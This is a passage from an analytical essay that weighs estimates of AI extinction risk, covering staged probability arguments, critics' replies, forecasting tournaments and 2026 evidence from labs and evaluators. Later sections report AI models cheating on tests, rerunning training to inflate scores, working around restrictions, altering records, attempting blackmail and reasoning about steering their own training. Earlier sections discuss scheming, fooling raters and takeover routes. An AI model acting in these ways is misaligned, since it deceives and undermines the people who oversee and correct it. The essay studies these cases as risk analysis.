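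Finally, a superintelligence might be unable to win. It might need to run experiments that it could not hide, or there may be no cheap technology that can kill everyone. Adelstein first gave it a 70 percent chance of being able to win. He raised this to 80 percent when he learned that advanced models might soon run on a personal computer, which moved his overall estimate from 2.3 to 2.6 percent.

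### Why an optimist finds the number alarming

Adelstein calls himself a rosy optimist by the standards of people who have looked into the subject, but he still thinks a risk of about one in forty is insane. He guesses this risk is about as dangerous as riding in a car driven by a ten-year-old who has never driven before. He also says a misaligned superintelligence is much more likely than a car accident to kill his readers.

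The comparison with car accidents treats the whole 2.6 percent as a risk of death, although his estimate also includes outcomes in which people survive but lose control of the world. For the risk of extinction alone to reach one percent, at least 39 percent of these catastrophes would have to kill everyone. One commenter on the review pointed out that the two outcomes may also need different inputs. Ordinary training might produce systems that care about people just enough to spare them, but not enough to leave them any real share of the future. That would count as a success when estimating extinction risk but a failure when estimating the risk of permanent disempowerment, so the same 70 percent figure cannot safely be used for both.

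Adelstein sorts opinion on AI risk into four camps. He puts himself among those who think the risk is serious but not very likely, with estimates he puts at perhaps 0.2 to 10 percent. He considers it unreasonable to dismiss the risk as well below 1 percent, because the evidence cannot support so much confidence.

Yet a few changes to his own numbers lead below 1 percent. If each of the two alignment protections has an 85 percent chance of working instead of 70, the total is:

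0.9 × 0.15 × 0.15 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.0065, or about 0.65 percent

Slightly more than 81 percent for each is enough to bring the total down to 1 percent. Someone who says 85 percent for each does not sound close to certain about either, but together the two numbers imply almost 98 percent confidence that alignment succeeds one way or the other, compared with 91 percent on Adelstein's figures. Whether that is too confident depends on how likely the better methods would be to work once ordinary training had failed. The main reply to Adelstein is also strongest on this point.

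### Harms on each protection

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote the reply, *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* (2026). While writing it, he discussed the argument with Adelstein, who agreed to his paraphrase of the five stages.

Harms first asked what period the 10 percent covered, and Adelstein said he meant any time up to the very distant future. The 10 percent is therefore the chance that nobody ever builds superintelligence. Harms called this a wild claim but did not press the point, because the 10 percent includes the possibility of a global ban. The 2.6 percent therefore has no end date either. Someone who accepted the other four numbers but thought superintelligence had only a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2100 would put the risk from systems built this century at 1.4 percent.

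Harms also objects to counting bans because the book's title is a conditional claim about what happens if someone builds superintelligence, and a ban doesn't refute it. He would replace the five stages with two. The first is that people might not build superintelligence, perhaps because of a warning shot, and the second is that it might turn out fine if they do. Given that superintelligence exists, Adelstein's numbers imply a 2.9 percent risk, which rises to 7.2 percent (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8) if nobody shuts it down after a near-miss. Harms thinks that anyone who puts the risk below 5 percent once superintelligence exists is overconfident or uninformed. Adelstein's estimate is below 5 percent only because he counts a late ban as a protection.

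Harms denies that ordinary training has aligned existing models. He thinks they look friendly mostly because they are too weak to do serious harm, and he points to chatbots that have flattered users or behaved aggressively. Training on human approval rewards an AI for telling people what they want to hear; if slaveholders had done the rating, he says, the AI would have learned to defend slavery. Developers also cannot penalise an attempted takeover unless something like one happens in training, and a more capable system is more likely to recognise a staged test. Adelstein conceded in their exchange that earlier models had been harmless more because they did not act much like agents than because they were nice, which is a significant concession because the systems in his calculation are agents.

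Harms criticised reinforcement learning from human feedback in particular, but a commenter called 1a3orn pointed out that Adelstein had used the name loosely for current alignment methods in general. Harms checked with Adelstein and accepted the correction. 1a3orn also objected that Harms had moved from asking whether training can instil ordinary decency to asking whether a model has the right views on unsolved questions in ethics. In 1a3orn's view, an AI only has to act well enough in its role to avoid irreversible mistakes. Harms agreed that perfection was unnecessary, but wanted a higher standard than the human one for systems that could have far more power than any person. The exchange gives reasons to doubt the 70 percent figure, mainly that good behaviour in weak systems is limited evidence about strong ones, but it does not show that the right number is close to zero.

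Better methods can save everyone only if researchers find them in time and every developer whose systems matter uses them. Harms notes that if safe methods cost more, competition could stop companies from adopting them. He also asks how detecting scheming would help. Researchers who catch a model scheming can retrain it, but this may only teach it to hide the scheming. They can also raise the alarm, but Adelstein has already counted shutdowns and bans elsewhere in his estimate.

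Getting AI to do the research has a similar difficulty. An untrustworthy system's work needs checking, and experts have disagreed for years about which approaches to alignment could succeed. Adelstein argued that people could check an AI's proposal even if they could not have invented it. Harms answers that understanding most of a proposal is not enough, just as checking 90 percent of an untrusted contractor's code would not let a bank rely on the software.

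Harms is least persuaded by the 60 percent for a near-miss followed by a shutdown. He lists five things that would have to happen:

- The AI does something frightening.
- People notice.
- They unite to stop it.
- They win.
- They then ban the technology more or less permanently, even though it already exists.

If each of the five had an 80 percent chance, all five would happen about 33 percent of the time. Each would need a chance of about 90 percent to bring the total to 60 percent. Harms adds that Chernobyl did not close the world's nuclear power stations, and that governments might respond to an AI-made bioweapon by taking over the research and racing one another. Adelstein had told Harms that the first murder by an AI, or a long-running criminal enterprise, might be enough of a warning. The precedent is weaker than Adelstein suggests, and the smallest warning he thinks might be enough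 looks too small to produce a worldwide ban. But Harms's list has the same weakness that he finds in Adelstein's calculation, since people who had already united and defeated a dangerous AI would be much more likely than usual to ban the next one.

Harms also thinks a superintelligence would probably have the means to win. This step of the calculation assumes that nobody has stopped it, so it could have money, human allies and access to laboratories, and it could copy itself. It would not have to fight a war if it could outcompete people economically or persuade them to hand over control. Even if Adelstein agreed with him completely on this step, the total would rise only from 2.6 to 3.2 percent.

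### Whether conditioning answers the charge

Harms accuses Adelstein of the multiple-stage fallacy in all three forms Yudkowsky describes: failing to update enough after each stage, ignoring alternative routes, and giving middling probabilities to a long list of stages. Adelstein anticipated this charge in his review, where he says that he estimated each probability assuming the earlier protections had failed, and that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply. In Nate Silver's staged forecast of Donald Trump's chances, he argues, success at the first few stages would have made success at the rest very likely. He thinks his own case is different because a misaligned AI that had escaped every safeguard might still be unable to defeat humanity.

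This is correct as a point about the formula. It also answers another commenter, who asked why Adelstein combined the stages as if they were independent. But labeling a probability "given that the earlier protections failed" does not ensure that it has been adjusted enough to reflect those failures.

The two alignment protections show the problem. Suppose alignment is either tractable, with a probability of 75 percent, or very hard, with a probability of 25 percent. Any given approach works 90 percent of the time if alignment is tractable and 10 percent of the time if it is very hard. Before anyone has tried anything, ordinary training has a 70 percent chance of success:

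0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Better methods, considered alone, have the same 70 percent. Now suppose ordinary training fails. Failure is much more common when alignment is very hard, so the probability that it is very hard rises from 25 to 75 percent:

0.25 × 0.9 / 0.30 = 0.75

The chance that better methods work is then 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1, or 30 percent. Replacing the second 70 percent with this number raises Adelstein's total to 6 percent.

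These inputs are only illustrative, and Adelstein could reject them. But to keep his 70 percent estimate after such a failure, he would need better methods to work about 62 percent of the time when alignment is very hard, even if they worked 95 percent of the time when it is tractable. That is possible if the better methods are very different from the training that failed. It is harder to believe because his list of them includes directing a system's drives through reinforcement learning and training it in many environments. Harms objects that someone who has reached this stage already knows that those methods did not work. Harms suggests merging the two protections into one with a 91 percent chance of success, which leaves the arithmetic unchanged but makes the claim more conspicuous.

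Harms is right about these two stages. Adelstein's defence shows that he asked the correct question, but his reasons for the second 70 percent partly repeat his reasons for the first.

Adelstein also says that the total would still be low if we took an outside view of each step, meaning a general guess that does not depend on the details. Giving every step 50 percent yields 3.1 percent, close to his own estimate. Harms replies with a survival story divided into years. Someone who knows nothing specific about 2093 might give humanity a 99 percent chance of surviving AI that year. If they give the same chance to every year of a century, the chance of destruction is 63 percent. Giving 50 percent to each of Harms's own two stages yields 25 percent. As with Carlsmith's premises and the four survival stories, the result of giving every step 50 percent depends only on the number of steps.

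*My P(doom) is 17.42%*, another staged estimate, shows how much the structure of the model can affect the result. Its author had previously applied an adjustment to a staged argument that cut the risk by more than a factor of ten, and later decided that the adjustment was a mistake. Most of the rise to 17.42 percent came from changing the model, and only a modest part came from new evidence.

| Change to Adelstein's numbers | Total |
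|---|---|
| No change | 2.6% |
| Each alignment protection works 85% of the time | 0.65% |
| Better methods work 30% of the time after ordinary training fails | 6.0% |
| A near-miss leads to a shutdown 33% of the time | 4.3% |
| Better methods at 30%, shutdown at 33%, and an AI that can certainly win | 12.7% |

### The missing routes and the rest of the risk

Harms lists several routes to catastrophe that the five stages leave out. People could use an obedient superintelligence to do something horrific. If attack is much easier than defence, a single power-hungry system could hold humanity hostage even if most systems were aligned. People could also lose control gradually, as AI outcompetes them or as they give up more and more to keep pace with it. There may also be routes nobody has thought of.

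Adelstein's stages do not account for a single rogue system. In the paraphrase he accepted, ordinary training succeeds if the large majority of powerful AIs end up aligned, which leaves room for a dangerous exception. Besides the unknown routes to extinction, his estimate also omits unknown routes to survival, a factor he considered adding but left out. An incomplete list of protections makes the risk look too high, as Dung argued about the four survival stories, so the omissions do not all bias the estimate in the same direction.

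Adelstein did allow for misuse in a separate estimate of about 8 percent for catastrophes from other uses of AI, compared with 2.6 percent for misalignment. If the two do not overlap, they add up to about 10.6 percent, but the sum is rough because the 8 percent is for the near future and the 2.6 percent has no end date. It is also unclear whether the 8 percent includes a gradual loss of control that nobody intends.

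The smaller number, 2.6 percent, is the one people repeat. It is in the title of a Doom Debates podcast episode, *His P(Doom) Is Only 2.6%* (2026), in which the host, Liron Shapira, presses the multiple-stage objection. Shapira's own estimate is 50 percent, but he and Adelstein agree that a global pause might be necessary.

The 8 percent matters more for a one-percent floor than the disputed stages do. Cutting the misalignment risk to 0.65 percent would still leave Adelstein's total above 8 percent. But he gives no calculation for the 8 percent, so readers can't check it step by step.

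## Optimists and forecasters at or below one percent

Adelstein counts himself an optimist, but his chain of protections still leaves a 2.6 percent risk. In their essay *AI is easy to control* (2023), the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope put the risk lower, at about 1 percent, and called it "a tail risk worth considering". A reader might treat such an estimate as a floor because it comes from people who were arguing that the danger is small.

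### Why Belrose and Pope expect control

Belrose and Pope compare training an AI with raising a child. Parents cannot see inside a child's brain or edit it, so they rely on role models, rewards and punishments. These tools are crude and sometimes backfire, yet most people turn out reasonably decent. AI developers have better tools. They can read every number in a neural network and use gradient descent, the standard training method, to adjust the numbers that would change a particular behaviour. They control everything the system sees, and they can reset its memory and repeat an experiment exactly, which no psychologist can do with a person.

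They expect the same tools to work against deception. If a system is secretly plotting to kill people, the circuits that do the plotting could instead be improving its performance, so gradient descent will tend to dismantle them. They also expect control to extend to superhuman AI, since each generation of controllable systems can help people control the next.

Steven Byrnes (2023) replied in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* that even an easy technical solution would leave a great deal of risk, because some people would not use it. Someone will want an AI that pursues a goal single-mindedly, perhaps to win a war or get rich. Others will think it wrong to build only subservient machines, or will trust a safeguard that does not work. Byrnes expects uncontrolled systems to exist alongside well-supervised ones, and the outcome then depends on regulation and on whether attack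 is easier than defence. He does not think anyone who considers this carefully can put the risk at 1 percent.

This objection weakens the 1 percent estimate the most. If technical control has a 0.5 percent chance of failing, the total stays within 1 percent only if uncontrolled systems that somebody chose to build add no more than another 0.5 percent. Belrose and Pope spend most of their essay on technical control, so they give much less support for the second figure.

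Byrnes also thinks their argument covers only systems trained like current language models. He expects the most powerful AI to keep learning as it works, as a brain does, so a test of it may no longer apply once it has changed. Belrose answered that the argument applies whenever developers adjust a network directly, and that they can include continual learning in their tests. Another commenter, Kaj Sotala, pointed out that someone who had studied him closely for a year could still predict him fairly well after he read the morning paper. Byrnes replied that years of learning on the job would be a better comparison.

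Sam Marks, who commented on the same page, agreed that developers have real advantages and was very optimistic about systems not much smarter than the smartest humans. But he worried about much smarter systems deployed in the world, where people would struggle to monitor them. Training rewards answers that look good to the people rating them, and a capable enough system might learn to fool the raters. It might not try until it could do this well, in which case tests on weaker systems would give no warning.

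Marks thought his biggest disagreement with Belrose and Pope was about each generation of AI helping to control the next. Without a concrete plan for how this would work, he did not accept that the risk from its failure was below 1 percent. Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter, argued that such a plan would have to do more than stop each generation from causing a catastrophe. If the systems did not also have good goals, they could cooperate until people could no longer check their work, and then turn on them.

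Nate Soares also argued, in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, that developers can inspect all the numbers in a network but understand little of what they do, and that research on understanding them is slow. Belrose was mostly unpersuaded by these objections, and in later comments still rejected the counting argument for scheming, which holds that training will probably produce a scheming system because many more possible goals lead to scheming than to honest behaviour.

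### What an optimist's one percent is worth

Belrose and Pope's estimate of 1 percent is an informed judgement, but it does not follow from their argument. The reasons they give for thinking the risk is low would fit 0.1 percent about as well.

People who argue that a danger is small have little motive to exaggerate it, so their estimates are still evidence, and a sceptic at 0.01 percent should ask why they did not go lower. But "1 percent" may be just a round number for "small", and someone who thought the risk was 0.01 percent would be less likely to call it worth considering. Other informed people do give lower estimates. Thorstad's was 0.00002 percent, and LeCun's is below 0.01 percent. If the case for a one percent minimum rests on what optimists concede, a lower estimate from an equally well-informed optimist undermines it.

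It is also unclear which outcome the 1 percent describes. Byrnes introduces it as the risk of human extinction but later treats it as the probability of a catastrophic AI takeover. If it is the probability of a takeover that some people might survive, the corresponding extinction risk is below 1 percent.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports on a much larger exercise. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts estimated the risks from AI, nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and other sources. They forecast and debated in four stages, and could earn money for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

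The superforecasters' median probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 0.38 percent. The domain experts' median was 3 percent, about eight times as high. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 1 and 6 percent.

The debates were supposed to narrow such gaps. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was for experts to supply knowledge and superforecasters to supply skill at prediction, so that the two groups would converge. They did not, and few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. Some participants later pointed to practical problems, including replies that could take more than a week, notes written in a hurry, and one participant's team that was a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. A debate held under those conditions is weak evidence about whether either side's arguments should have persuaded the other.

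The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42 percent of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. The dropout rate was 51 percent among experts and 19 percent among superforecasters. One commenter suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas, which would raise their estimates. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and disease, so part of the gap may come from how dangerous people think the world is in general.

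The wording of the questions could also matter. The same project included the survey in which example odds lowered college graduates' estimates by nearly six orders of magnitude. An institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on experts and superforecasters, who had firmer views or more practice with probabilities. Another commenter replied that an effect of three orders of magnitude would be much smaller but would still change everything. Until someone tests the effect on these groups, the 0.38 percent estimate is less precise than its two decimal places suggest.

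### Starting from comparable cases

The optimists and the tournament's forecasters had no record of past AI catastrophes to work from. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Zach Freitas-Groff instead collected reference classes, which are groups of past events that resemble the one in question. He used how often those events ended badly to form a prior, a starting estimate made before considering more specific arguments.

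| Reference class | Lowest value | Highest value | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species lost after a much more intelligent one appears | 0% | 67% | 6.7% |
| Extinction from a threatening invention | 0.61% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Serious defects in products | almost 0% | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Extinction from AI systems like those built so far | 0% | 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0% | 0.056% | 0.005% |

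Different ways of combining the classes give priors from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with averages between about 0.03 and 4 percent. The summary describes these as risks of extinction by 2070, but the calculations cover the first fifty years after superhuman AI appears. The estimates would be lower for anyone who doubts that it will appear.

The row for inventions shows how much depends on judgement. No invention has caused human extinction, so the observed frequency is zero, and Freitas-Groff needs a rule that turns a run of harmless inventions into a small positive number. His rule starts from a standard statistical prior, under which the estimate after n harmless inventions is:

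0.5 / (n + 1)

After 7 inventions this gives 6.25 percent, after 49 it gives 1 percent, and after 81 it gives 0.61 percent. On this calculation, the class supports a one-percent floor only if history contains no more than 49 inventions that looked threatening, and Freitas-Groff has to judge that number subjectively. The result also depends on the starting prior. A prior that treats every possible level of risk as equally likely gives 1 / (n + 2), or almost 2 percent after 49 inventions.

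The choice between classes matters even more. An asteroid does not plan or resist, so the last row probably understates the danger from AI that does. The first row is based on humans' effect on other animals, and using that to predict AI's effect on humans comes close to assuming the conclusion that sceptics dispute. Freitas-Groff calls the work rough, and some of the summary figures cannot be right. For AI systems to date, he reports a geometric mean of 0.139 percent, which is higher than the largest value in the class.

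His classes count against extreme confidence in either direction. Most of them don't support a risk above 50 percent, and several make one percent look like an ordinary estimate. They also suggest that AI would end up controlling, on average, about 16 to 26 percent of the resources now available to humans, so a substantial loss of control looks considerably more likely than extinction.

### How far to trust the forecasters' record

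By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, covering bioweapons, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and AI progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The institute's full report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, found that superforecasters and experts had done about equally well overall. Experts did better on AI. They had given an average probability of 24.6 percent to the AI advances that happened, compared with 9.7 percent from superforecasters, according to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference work.

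On average, both groups, especially the superforecasters, had thought these advances unlikely. These errors were about how quickly AI improves, which mainly affects when transformative AI arrives. An extinction estimate also depends on the risk after it arrives.

Superforecasters in the exercise on Carlsmith's premises gave artificial general intelligence a 40 percent chance of arriving by 2070. If the tournament's superforecasters had given it the same chance by 2100, treating arrival as certain would raise their estimate of extinction risk from 0.38 percent to 0.95 percent, still just short of one percent. But 40 percent is probably too low for 2100, which allows thirty more years. If they had started at 80 percent, their estimate would rise only to about 0.48 percent.

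The record also has some bearing on how likely extinction is if superhuman AI arrives. Faster progress leaves less time for safety research and more of the century in which something can go wrong. People who underestimated AI's progress may also underestimate what it could do against human opposition. But no one has a record of predicting whether societies survive superhuman AI, and shorter-term questions are a poor substitute. The most and least worried participants in the tournament agreed surprisingly closely on 45 shorter-run indicators but disagreed enormously about extinction, so how those indicators turn out will do little to show which group is right.

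Carlsmith suggests that forecasters test themselves against the rule that a person's current probability should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. Someone at 1 percent should therefore think it less than 10 percent likely that they will ever reach 10 percent, and someone at 0.38 percent should put that chance below 3.8 percent. This is a demanding standard for people whom AI progress has already surprised. They could still be right, because they may have good reasons to think humans will contain the technology.

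### Averaging over disagreement

A person who privately favours a low estimate may still have to report a higher one, because other informed people disagree and might be right. Suppose someone gives 90 percent credence to the view that the risk is 1 percent, 2 percent to the view that it is 30 percent, and 8 percent to the view that there is no risk at all. Their overall estimate should be:

0.90 × 1% + 0.02 × 30% + 0.08 × 0% = 1.5%

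The small weight on the alarming view accounts for 0.6 of the 1.5 percentage points. The 8 percent weight on the view that there is no risk lowers the total very little, because the main view's estimate was already close to zero and a risk cannot go below that.

The example reaches one percent easily because the risk under its main view is already one percent. If the risk under that view were 0.1 percent, the total would be 0.69 percent. More generally, anyone who gives more than 3.3 percent credence to the view that the risk is 30 percent must put the overall risk above one percent, whatever else they believe. With the tournament's medians, someone who starts from the superforecasters' 0.38 percent has to give the experts' 3 percent a weight of about 24 percent before the average reaches one percent.

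How much weight to give other people's views is a judgement, and it can affect an estimate more than the evidence does. Liam Robins (2025), in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, gave an itemised estimate that was already above one percent. In the later *My P(doom) is 17.42%*, Robins estimated 42.22 percent from a personal reading of the arguments, then discounted that to 17.42 percent.

In the discussion under Chappell's post, David Mathers argued that a person should move somewhat toward the views of credible experts who disagree, even after hearing their reasons and finding them unconvincing, because anyone's assessment of an argument can be mistaken. fergusq called this an appeal to authority and wanted to judge only the arguments. If the aim is an accurate probability, Mathers has the better case, because someone who ignores other people's judgement is treating their own as infallible.

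Yarrow Bouchard objected that if disagreement alone is enough to give a view a percent or two, then belief in alien visitors, extrasensory perception and Hinduism must get the same. Clever people have spent years studying alien visitors and extrasensory perception and believe in them, and far more professors believe in Hinduism than in the imminent arrival of general AI. Bouchard would defer to climate scientists because they belong to an established scientific community with reliable ways of producing knowledge, but did not think that believers in near-term AI had earned the same deference.

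Mathers replied that advanced AI, unlike supernatural claims, does not conflict with known physics, and that the people worried about it include leading researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. He admitted that outside clear cases it is hard to tell how much deference a group deserves. His reply is more convincing about the arrival of general AI, their main topic, than about extinction, because skill at building AI is only partly relevant to judging whether humans could survive losing control of it. Bouchard's objection rules out simply counting how many people are worried, but a sceptic still needs a reason to give the views of Hinton and the others less than 3 percent weight.

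### The chance that the reasoning is wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg offer an argument that does not require deference to anyone. They were writing about physics experiments, for which scientists had calculated extremely small chances of disaster. A calculation of that kind gives the risk only if the reasoning behind it is sound, so the full probability has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the reasoning is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

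When the calculated risk is tiny, most of the total risk comes from the chance that the argument is flawed. If an argument puts the risk at one in a million, but has a 1 percent chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 5 percent if it were, the total is about 0.05 percent, 500 times the calculated figure. Experts do make errors like this. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing to the explosion, which was about two and a half times as powerful as they had predicted.

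The argument is very effective against the lowest estimates of AI risk. Thorstad's estimate is 0.00002 percent, or one in five million. Suppose that if his reasoning is mistaken, the risk is even 1 percent. His estimate can then be right only if the chance of a mistake is below one in 50,000, and very few philosophical arguments are that reliable. Grilo's guess of one in ten million over the next decade has the same problem.

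This argument does not lead to one percent by itself, and in the example it gave only 0.05 percent. To reach one percent, a person might need a 10 percent chance that the reasoning is flawed and a 10 percent risk if it is, and a sceptic can reject either number. An argument for safety can also fail without disaster being likely. The argument moves estimates away from zero, but how far depends on what a person would believe without the reasoning in question. It also limits high estimates, since someone who is 99.9 percent sure of doom has to be almost certain of every step in their reasoning.

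### What disagreement among experts shows

Deference is easier to justify if the people who disagree have considered the same arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people working in AI and found that many had not. Sixty-three percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Their beliefs fell into two clusters, with some seeing AI as a controllable tool and others expecting it to become an uncontrollable agent. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 percent agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

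Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the safety literature. If so, a low estimate from someone who hasn't encountered the arguments should count for less. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated was weak, at 0.23, and accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in answers. People who are already worried are also more likely to read the literature, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from one AI safety fellowship. Only about a tenth of the people Field emailed replied.

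Seventy-seven percent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and forty-three percent said that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. A person could hold both views whether they put extinction risk at 0.1 percent or 5 percent, so agreement with the first statement doesn't imply an estimate of at least one percent.

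Field also had participants read a short passage, usually a warning about AI or another dangerous technology, and then asked for their views again. Their answers barely changed. If unfamiliarity were the main cause of the disagreement, the reading should have changed them more, although a few minutes with one excerpt is a weak test.

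## Evidence for and against the common premises

By the end of 2026, anyone estimating the risk could draw on test results, incident reports and data from inside AI companies. This evidence is much more relevant to some of the four premises in the opening example than to others.

### Arrival

The example gives transformative AI a 70 percent chance of arriving this century. The best recent evidence on the pace of progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave METR's researchers about 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The researchers would not be surprised if the true multiple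 were closer to 1.3 or 3.

Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and thinks that most of the current acceleration probably comes from using AI to do the research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff with access to the strongest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. Progress has sped up by far less than that, so either the staff overrate the help they get, or the parts of the work that AI cannot speed up now take most of the time. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and it is not confident in its current view.

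Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could still be explained by one jump in otherwise steady progress. The unreleased models rule that out. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

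Tests of AI working alone point the other way. Epoch AI, a research group, gave two leading models 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) compares the results with a method recently published by human researchers, which neither model had seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15 percent after an adjustment for how much its method slowed training. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older techniques. Anthropic's Fable 5 found nothing that worked. Two newer models also fell short of the human method, even though their training data probably included it.

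A team based at Princeton describes a similar failure in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. Its agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' authors, who reviewed both attempts, rejected them. The agents had dropped their most ambitious aims within a day, and they finished with more than half of their running budget unspent. The reviewers knew that AI had written the attempts and may have preferred their own approach, and two papers are a small sample. Epoch's test is smaller still, since it used a single method.

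METR estimated how much faster researchers work with AI, while the Epoch and Princeton tests show how much AI can do without them, so all the results could be right. OpenAI's figures suggest the same division of labour. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human work in the company's research organisation, but agents rarely did the high-level planning.

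The example's long deadline weakens the evidence against arrival. An agent's failure to invent a training method in 2026 is a reason to doubt that AI research will be automated in 2027, but hardly any reason to doubt that it will be by 2060. If the acceleration lasts, it also shortens very long timelines considerably. Someone who thought in 2025 that transformative AI was 100 years of progress away would, at twice the pace, expect it in 2075 instead of 2125. But the acceleration may not last. Well-specified tasks are also the kind that AI learns most easily, and a political halt could stop progress even if the technology could advance further. Even so, a 70 percent chance of arrival by the end of the century now looks low.

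None of this shows that the systems are dangerous. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

### Misaligned goals

Developers have many examples of AI systems doing things nobody wanted. Most are local failures, in which a system cheats or oversteps to finish its current task and has no further aim afterward. A motive for takeover requires a lasting goal, one that persists across tasks and gives the system a reason to gain resources or resist correction when its instructions call for neither. The 30 percent in the example refers to dangerous goals of this lasting kind.

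Cheating is the best-documented local failure. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested on the same setup. In one task the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. The cheating made the model's abilities hard to measure. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR's estimate of how long a task the model could handle ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the attempts that involved cheating.

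Both models in Epoch's main test cheated too. When they could not make progress, they repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate the results. Owen and Bye do not know how much of this was deliberate and how much was confusion, but better instructions may not fix a system that recognises a result as misleading and reports it anyway.

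Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders. Anthropic judged the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

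Some of the most alarming incidents had a mundane cause. In one group of cybersecurity evaluations, testers told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, one model then published a malicious software package, and another attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. The models were doing roughly what the exercise called for while mistaken about where they were. Such a mistake can do serious damage, but it is poor evidence that a model has goals beyond the exercise.

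Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026) that the model occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions during training will affect later versions of itself. A system that wanted to keep its goals through training would have to reason this way. GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted, but Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. The finding supports the claim that a model can come to treat training as something to steer, but leaves open whether a model would do so for a purpose its developers oppose.

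Models have also acted on motives of their own in case studies on Anthropic's alignment blog. They disobeyed a user's instructions in order to protect another model, influence an evaluation or steer a human colleague, and some altered records or hid a code change. This goes beyond cutting corners on a task, but none of it amounts to a plan that continues after the task ends.

Developers have also reported good behaviour. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, although in rare cases it had tried to game its grading during training. Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the tests in which earlier models resorted to blackmail. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a search through recent evaluations run in the company's own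 sandbox, an isolated testing environment. The search found no case of a model breaking out to reach outside systems that were off limits, though models had made use of several configuration mistakes. These results would carry more weight if capable models could not tell a test from real use.

Local failures may also come to resemble the pursuit of a lasting goal as tasks get longer. Money and influence are of little help to a model that cheats to finish an afternoon's programming. If a company asks the same model to run a division for three years, Carlsmith's point that power helps with almost any goal starts to apply, even if the model has no goal beyond the task. But this is an inference from short tasks to long ones, and developers might train models not to cheat before giving them such work.

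The evidence makes extreme probabilities harder to defend, but it isn't enough to determine a specific one. Someone who puts the premise at 2 percent has to explain why training that often produces cheating will almost never produce anything worse, while someone who puts it at 90 percent has to explain why so much testing has found so little that looks like a lasting, hostile aim.

### Undetected failure

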